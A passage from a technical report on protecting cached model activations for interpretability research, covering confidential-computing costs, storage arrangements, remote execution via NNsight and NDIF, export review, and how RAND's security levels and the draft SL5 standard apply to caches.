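Real kernels won't reach the limit in the last row. But the path may be slower than Yin and Wang found. Asad and Grunseid give its speed as about 10 gigabytes a second in one place and 3.5 in another. At the lower speed, copying a batch would take 17 milliseconds, longer than the B300 needs for the arithmetic even without sparse kernels.

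Developers can avoid much of this overhead. They can halve the copying time by storing activations at 16 bits instead of 32, and they can train several dictionaries on a single copy of each batch. Training a dictionary of this size with Adam takes about 15 gigabytes of GPU memory, so a B300 could hold ten of them. Copying activations one at a time would be much slower, because each copy has a fixed overhead of about a third of a millisecond in Yin and Wang's tests, and a batch of 4,096 would take more than a second.

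The activations also have to get from the disk to the processor. In tests by Sommer and colleagues, an ordinary virtual machine read 13.4 gigabytes a second from solid-state storage, while a confidential one read 6.6, or 4.1 with standard disk encryption. That would be enough for three trainers as fast as Gemma Scope's, but only just enough for one B300 without sparse kernels. CVM-Store decrypts some of the data while the rest is still arriving, which brings encrypted reads of large files to within 1 to 19 per cent of the disk's full speed.

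Reading the cache in order also helps. *Policy-Compliant Cloud Storage Systems* (2026) reports that a confidential virtual machine read small blocks at 57 per cent of the hardware's normal speed in sequence but only 27 per cent in random order. An ordinary virtual machine did little better, so most of this loss does not come from encryption. A developer should therefore shuffle the activations beforehand, or in memory, rather than read them from the disk in random order.

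### Several GPUs and several machines

Splitting a large dictionary's latents across GPUs keeps the traffic between them low. For the dictionary in the example, the GPUs combine 1/64 as much data as they would if each held a full copy. Encryption should have little effect on a single Blackwell machine, where Asad and Grunseid found that it slowed the links by 10 to 18 per cent.

Training across several machines is harder because NVIDIA's confidential mode stops network cards from reading a GPU's memory directly, as they normally can. The data has to pass through the CPUs and the slow encrypted path at both ends. In the earlier GPT-4 example, each batch of reconstructions contained 1.6 billion numbers, or 3.2 gigabytes at 16 bits. Sending and receiving that much at 10 gigabytes a second would take about 0.6 seconds, while the arithmetic for a batch takes about one second. Combining the results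 within each machine first would reduce the traffic, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

The encrypted path to the processor should slow the recording of activations less. Goodfire's machines recorded 14,000 tokens a second from Kimi K2 Thinking, or about 200 megabytes a second before compression. That is less than 2 per cent of what a B300 can send back to the processor in confidential mode. Encryption between the GPUs may matter more. In Asad and Grunseid's tests with eight GPUs, the loss was 14 per cent for answers of 256 tokens but only 1 per cent for answers of 2,048, because processing the prompt needs much more traffic between GPUs than generating text does. Recording consists almost entirely of prompt processing, so its loss is probably nearer 14 per cent.

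### Where to keep the cache and train

A developer can train its dictionaries in the secured environment that holds the weights, in a separate cluster, or on the fly without storing activations. It can also keep everything inside the secured environment and let researchers send in their code.

| Arrangement | Cost | Research flexibility | What can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache with the weights | Secured disks and GPUs, which may be scarce | Retraining at will, but only with approved software | Weights and cache, if someone breaks in |
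| Cache in a separate cluster | Ordinary hardware, plus a transfer channel | Highest | The whole cache; weights through the transfer channel |
| Training on the fly | The model runs throughout training | Settings fixed in advance | No stored cache, but training code runs beside the weights |
| Remote execution | A model kept loaded, plus staff to run the service | Permitted operations only | Whatever the results contain |

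Keeping the cache with the weights avoids large transfers out of the building. The developer can still separate the cache from the weights there, for example by training the autoencoders in a confidential virtual machine that has the key to the cache but not to the weights. But NVIDIA's confidential mode disables detailed GPU profiling to avoid leaking protected data, so researchers will find it hard to work out why a new kernel is slow. They could develop the kernel outside on a public model and bring in only the finished version.

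A separate cluster is the most convenient option, and without confidential computing it has none of the slowdowns above. A thief who broke into it would get everything in the cache, possibly including recoverable text.

Training on the fly suits confidential hardware better than ordinary timings suggest, because the activations never have to cross the slow path. If the model and the trainer run on different GPUs in the same virtual machine, the activations can move between them over NVLink. Yin and Wang measured 510 gigabytes a second on such a connection, almost 400 times what the dictionary in the example needs. A shuffling buffer of a million activations takes up 14 gigabytes, so it also fits in GPU memory. The main drawbacks are having to regenerate the activations for every new round of training and running experimental code close to the weights.

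Wherever the developer stores a cache, it can encrypt it and release the key only to machines that pass attestation. This protects against stolen disks and backups, but not against a researcher whose program is allowed to use the key. Each cache could have its own key and an expiry date. If the developer deletes every copy of the key on that date, all encrypted copies of the cache become unreadable, including forgotten backups and temporary files from the shuffle. Lieberum and colleagues based their cost comparison on storing activations for 10 to 100 days, so an expiry date a few weeks away need not disrupt the work much.

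### Remote execution with NNsight and NDIF

Remote execution lets researchers study a model without having a copy of its weights. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, built a working version for open-weight models. NNsight is the software on the researcher's computer, and NDIF is the service that hosts the models. An experiment runs like this:

1. The researcher writes ordinary PyTorch code that reads or changes activations at chosen places in the model.
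2. NNsight records the operations as a graph instead of running them, and sends the graph to NDIF.
3. NDIF allows only operations on an approved list and gives users no direct access to the weights.
4. It runs the researcher's operations alongside the model's own computation.
5. It returns only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

Several researchers can share one loaded model because the approved list keeps their experiments apart. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with Garçon, an internal Anthropic tool that allows any code but needs a separate copy of the model for each user.

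Keeping the activations on the server also saves time. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Petals, which sends activations to the researcher's computer to be changed and then returns them to the server. NDIF was much faster for experiments that change activations over a connection of about 60 megabytes a second. At that speed, downloading the 110 terabytes of activations for one site of Gemma 2 9B would take three weeks.

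NNsight can express training loops, so in principle a researcher could train a dictionary on the server and receive only the result. But the published speed tests used a single batch of 32 examples, which is very different from training on billions of tokens.

NDIF would need stricter rules for a model with secret weights, because denying direct access to the weights is not enough to protect them. NDIF users can save activations, and in one speed test NDIF returned the model's final hidden states. This is harmless when anyone can download the weights. When the weights are secret, a user who can choose inputs and save the matching activations has the kind of access needed to use methods for extracting attention heads and MLP blocks.

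An output cap would help, because a thief can't recover a weight matrix from fewer bytes of results than the matrix contains. The developer could also let users save only averages, scores and other summaries. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider it technically feasible for companies to offer such a service while keeping their weights secret.

A company may also want to hide an outside auditor's code from its own staff. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) describes a way for two parties who don't trust each other to run code together in a confidential virtual machine, with an average overhead of 6 per cent. The test ran on an ordinary processor and moved very little data, so a job that reads large numbers of activations could be considerably slower.

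### Reviewing what leaves

In all four arrangements, researchers eventually want to take something out of the secured machines. The risk depends on what it is.

| Item | Approximate size | Main risk | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plots and summary tables | Kilobytes | Raw values or hidden data in an image file | Redraw the plot from approved numbers |
| Text examples for 1 million latents | 4 GB, with 20 examples of 200 characters each | Private text | Use public text, or search for personal details |
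| Strengths of all active latents on every token | Up to 2 KB per token | An approximate copy of the cache | Treat it as a cache |
| Dictionary for Kimi K2 Thinking | 4 GB to 1 TB, depending on the number of latents | Information about the model, or data hidden among the parameters | Round the parameters, or keep it inside |

Latent strengths are easy to overlook because they look like results rather than data. If about 300 latents are active on a token, listing them with their strengths takes less than 2 kilobytes. Anyone with the dictionary can multiply the strengths by its directions to recover most of the variance in the original activations. A developer that blocks exports of activations but allows exports of the strengths and the dictionary is therefore still exporting a compressed cache of the activations.

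Human reviewers can check a few plots, but they can't read gigabytes of text examples or inspect a billion parameters. A developer could let small summaries through after a quick check, scan larger text files automatically and require separate approval for dictionaries. The reviewer's own software should produce the final files, since a researcher's program could hide data in them.

A company can share results without sharing the dictionary, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. Gao and colleagues published complete autoencoders for GPT-2 small, whose weights were already public. For GPT-4, they released a visualiser for browsing the latents of the 16-million-latent dictionary. Outsiders can use it to check whether the latents seem meaningful, but they can't run the dictionary on new activations or repeat the training.

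## Security rules and laboratory practice: whether activations are protected like weights

Most written security rules for AI focus on a model's weights. Some also apply to activations, because they either limit everything that leaves the secured machines or protect any output that could help someone copy the model.

### RAND's recommendations

RAND limited its 2024 report to the weights for two reasons. The weights are the product of everything a developer has spent on data, computing power and research, and they are easier to guard than the model's architecture, which is a small amount of information that many employees need to know. RAND left the architecture, training data and source code for later work.

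An activation cache meets only one of these two tests. A developer can easily guard the cache's files, but a thief who has them can't simply run the model.

RAND's security levels give some protection to sensitive assets other than weights. Even at SL1, a developer restricts access to its code, its main data store and anything else the security team designates as sensitive, which could include activation caches. SL2 adds controls on any code that can access the weights. These controls cover the program that records activations, but it is unclear whether they cover the files it writes.

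Other rules limit the number of bytes that can leave, regardless of what they represent. In one SL3 arrangement, researchers can run any code next to the weights, and RAND suggests giving each of them a monthly output quota of 1 GB. That would allow about 70,000 activations from Kimi K2 Thinking at 16 bits per number, far more than Smith and colleagues needed to train their probes. RAND also suggests a limit of about 50 accounts. Together, their users could take out enough activations to train a small dictionary in six months, or the model's entire weights in just under a year.

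The quota is generous even for the larger models RAND had in mind. With weights of 1 TB, one researcher would use up RAND's yearly cap of 1 per cent in ten months.

RAND is unsure whether 1 per cent of the weights, or the same amount of information about them, would be useful to a thief, and warns that this assessment may change. For Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 per cent of the weights is 5.9 GB, the size of about 410,000 activations. That many activations from the right sites could determine a whole weight matrix, which is only a tiny part of the model.

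RAND also advises developers setting output limits to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than their files, because a thief could copy them at lower precision or take only some of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. The same applies to activations, which a thief can also compress or take in part.

At SL4, RAND allows the code running next to the weights to release only the model's response. This rule is meant to protect the weights, but in effect it also keeps activations inside.

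RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights covers techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems. It identifies 44 ways of stealing them, in nine categories. An activation cache doesn't fit this definition well, because it records how a model processes text rather than how to build a better one. The code that produces the cache might fit, and so might discoveries researchers make with the cache. RAND describes this framework as a way to assess protection, not a set of requirements.

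### The draft standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) extends protection beyond the weights. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants frontier developers to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed but do not necessarily endorse the result. The March 2026 version is a preliminary draft, mostly about measures that take years to prepare.

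The draft doesn't mention activations or caches by name. It does protect a model's outputs, because someone could use them to distil or reverse-engineer the model. Activations are not outputs in the everyday sense, but this reason applies at least as strongly to them as to text.

The design has two zones. The SL5 Network can link several buildings but has no connection to the outside world. Weight Enclaves inside that network hold the models that need SL5 protection. Work that requires direct access to the weights takes place in an enclave, and Thiergart and colleagues explicitly include mechanistic interpretability in that work. Other systems belong in the wider network.

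A developer would therefore have to record activations inside an enclave, but could train the sparse autoencoder in the wider network because training it doesn't require the model's weights. The cached activations would then have less protection than the weights, but much more than they would have on an ordinary cluster.

The cache is difficult to get out of the enclave because hardware limits the rate at which data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues assume that models are much larger than the outputs researchers need, and say the developer needs other controls if they aren't. This assumption doesn't hold for activation caches, since Goodfire's was about 55 times as large as the weights of the model it came from.

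They suggest that a developer save bandwidth by moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, or by processing results there and sending out only a summary. Summaries work for plots and statistics, but training a dictionary requires the activations themselves.

Physical media might offer another way to move a cache out of the enclave. The draft requires encrypted media for transfers that exceed the enclave's limit, but the rule appears in a passage about several enclaves, so it may not allow a developer to carry a cache into the wider network. RAND's own version of SL5 is clearer and stricter. It counts physical media toward its limit of 50 GB a month and allows each device to hold at most a hundredth of the weights' size. Goodfire's cache would need about 5,600 such devices.

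The draft also controls what enters the network. Data from outside waits in a separate staging area until automated screening clears it. The screening looks for jailbreaks and poisoned training data, among other things. It could delay research on refusals, because recording the relevant activations requires the kind of prompts the screening is meant to catch. A human reviewer can clear quarantined data, so the research would still be possible.

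Software may be the hardest part. Chips in an enclave would run only signed code, and the developer would have to prevent composition attacks, in which someone combines individually permitted operations to extract data. For example, recording activations requires a routine that copies numbers from the chip's memory, and an attacker who could make it read from a different address might use it to copy weights.

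Thiergart and colleagues describe two possible defences. Firmware could allow operations only in an approved order, or the developer could combine many operations into larger routines and check that these don't leak data. Whether such defences are feasible for mechanistic interpretability is on their list of open questions. The draft provides for this research in the enclave, but nobody yet knows whether it can run there under all the proposed rules.

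It is also unclear where AI systems would do interpretability research. The draft is mainly for developers close to automating AI research, and it places experiments run by AI models in the wider network, but interpretability work that needs the weights has to happen in an enclave. An AI system could presumably write its code outside the enclave and submit it for testing and signing, as a human researcher would.

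### General standards and legal definitions

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft as a set of additions to SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's control against exfiltration covers information of any kind, and the draft applies it specifically to models. Many of the catalogue's other controls leave blanks for each organisation to fill in, such as which commands require two people's approval. A developer could apply these controls to cached activations as strictly as to weights, or only to weights.

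California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. An activation doesn't meet this definition, because the model computes it anew for each text. The security measures in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI likewise centre on unreleased model parameters. A cache of activations may still have legal protection as a trade secret or, if it comes from users' conversations, as personal data.

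A company's security policy can have an equally narrow stated purpose. In May 2025, Anthropic described its ASL-3 standard as a way to prevent misuse of its models and theft of their weights. It has since rewritten the policy that contains the standard. Still, a measure meant for weights can protect other files. For example, Anthropic's egress limit would also slow the theft of cached activations.

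### What laboratories store and publish

Laboratories have published little about how they protect activations. Anthropic's 2024 engineering post mentions caching activations in Amazon's S3 but doesn't describe the cache's security. A developer can encrypt data in S3 and restrict who can read it, so the choice of service reveals little about how well Anthropic protected the cache.

In *Security*, a 2025 talk published by FAR.AI, a speaker from the SL5 Task Force said that some developers still kept weights on researchers' own hardware, including laptops. The speaker expected weights to be increasingly confined to data centres. A developer that let researchers keep weights on their own hardware is unlikely to have had stricter rules for activations.

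Publication decisions are easier to observe. Templeton and colleagues explain that Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary for safety and competitive reasons, so they withheld its size, left the units off certain plots and used a simplified tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.

If a plot of training compute includes units, readers can sometimes use it to estimate the model's size. Suppose a plot showed that training about 1 million latents on 10 billion tokens took $10^{21}$ FLOP. Using the earlier formula for training compute, $C \approx 12nMT$, a reader could calculate that the model's width was about 7,900 and estimate its size from that. Templeton and colleagues don't say whether they left out the units for this reason.

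| Model | Are the weights public? | What the developer published | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | No | Text examples for latents; results without the model's size | Templeton and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | No | A viewer for the latents | Gao and colleagues |
| GPT-2 small | Yes | Complete autoencoders | Gao and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 | Yes | Complete autoencoders | Lieberum and colleagues |
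| Gemma 3 | Yes | Complete autoencoders and transcoders | McDougall and colleagues |

In these examples, developers released whole dictionaries only for models whose weights were already public. This suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI consider the dictionaries for their closed-weight models sensitive, although commercial reasons alone could explain the pattern. It doesn't show whether they guard the underlying activations as strictly as the weights.

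### Protecting every cache like the weights

A developer could protect all its activation caches the same way as the weights. Thiergart and colleagues make a similar recommendation, to move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, but they don't apply it specifically to caches.

The best argument for protecting all activations like weights is that the developer doesn't have to predict what thieves will be able to do. Researchers are still finding new ways to recover text and weights, and a developer can't recall a stolen cache when someone invents a better attack. A single rule is also easy to follow. Nobody has to decide whether a dataset is sensitive, and a busy researcher can't choose the lower category to save time.

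The policy would take up more of the scarce secured machines and could make the weights less safe, because keeping the cache beside them would bring in more people and software. Some experts RAND interviewed wanted to limit authorised access to the weights to a few dozen people at most. RAND also doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass a strict security review, because they depend on so much other software.

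A developer could avoid this by building a second, equally well-protected enclave that holds cached activations but no weights. Researchers would then train dictionaries there without access to the model. The developer would have to pay for another secured facility and find a safe way to move the data into it.

### Grading caches by risk

Another option is to set the protection according to what a thief could do with each cache. The grade would depend on which sites the cache covers, whether its labels and token order survive, what text it came from and how many activations it contains. One possible scheme might look like this:

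| Cache | Main risk | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer, with tokens in order, from hidden reasoning | Distillation, recovery of weights, theft of reasoning | The same as the weights |
| Inputs and outputs of one MLP, even if shuffled | An approximate copy of that MLP | Close to that of the weights |
| One site, from private conversations | Recovery of private text | At least that of the conversations |
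| One site, from public text, shuffled and unlabelled | Training a dictionary; perhaps distillation if someone restores the text | A separate guarded cluster |
| A few thousand activations from public prompts | Training a small probe | That of ordinary confidential data |

This approach would let researchers do much of their work outside the most restricted machines. It would also give developers a reason to remove labels, use public text and record fewer sites, because each step could lower the grade. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that stored activations deserve the same privacy protection as stored prompts. Their argument fits this approach because it ties protection to the source text.

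The policy's weakness is that the grades can be wrong. Two harmless caches may become dangerous together, for example if one contains a layer's inputs and the other its outputs for the same tokens. Small samples also add up if a researcher exports one every week. The developer would therefore need to keep a record of all exports and grade them together. Some grades would also rest on little evidence, and if inversion methods improve, a stolen cache could reveal more than its low grade assumed.

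### Keeping no stored cache

A developer could also train its dictionaries on activations as the model produces them, without caching any. This is especially useful for private conversations, because the developer wouldn't create another lasting copy of them or have to track backups and temporary files.

Without stored activations, the developer would have to run the model again for every new round of training, and surprising results would be harder to investigate. A researcher who found a strange latent months later would need to reproduce the activations that created it. A saved list of the input texts would help, but only while the developer still had that version of the model.

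In the draft SL5 design, training on activations as the model generates them would have to happen inside an enclave, where every code change needs testing and signing. The trainer would still hold some activations in memory for shuffling, so an attacker who took control of it could copy them as they passed through.

### Moving interpretability research inside

Strict rules could slow AI safety research. One reply is that researchers can work inside the secured environment and take out only their conclusions. RAND and Thiergart et al. both expect at least some interpretability research to happen this way.

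This avoids the large transfers, but how well it works for researchers depends on what they may do inside.

In the isolated network that RAND describes at SL3, researchers could explore activations much as they do now, but would have to be there in person. Thiergart and colleagues prohibit interactive coding in the SL5 enclave, so a researcher there couldn't look at a latent, change one line of code and immediately try again.

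At SL4, RAND proposes a waiting period of at least 24 hours for changes to the code that controls access to the weights. If this rule also applied to the code for recording activations, twenty changes made one after another would take at least twenty days, when an interpretability researcher might otherwise make them in an afternoon.

The restrictions on people also matter. Anthropic's interpretability team had 18 members in 2024 and planned to hire at least seven more. It could have fit within RAND's limit of 50 people for an isolated network at SL3, though other teams would also need some of those places. Its members lived in five cities, from San Francisco to London, and Anthropic allowed remote work if employees spent about a quarter of their time in an office.

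That arrangement would be difficult to keep at SL5. The draft allows access from remote offices only if they meet the same physical standards as the rest of the network. Researchers would need the highest level of vetting or a constant escort, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times. Thiergart and colleagues would also ban wireless devices and video calls in these areas.

A developer could reduce the disruption by splitting the work. The draft permits less dangerous models outside the enclaves and lets researchers test code in the wider SL5 Network before full human review. Researchers could develop a method there on a smaller model, then submit the finished program to run on the frontier model. If the developer also found a safe way to move a cache into the wider network, researchers could experiment with dictionaries there without waiting for approval to run code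 beside the weights.

This would work best for routine jobs, such as training the same kind of dictionary for each new version of a model. It would work less well when a researcher doesn't yet know what to look for, or when the behaviour being studied exists only in the most capable model. Those investigations may matter most for safety, and they require researchers to move quickly from one question to the next.
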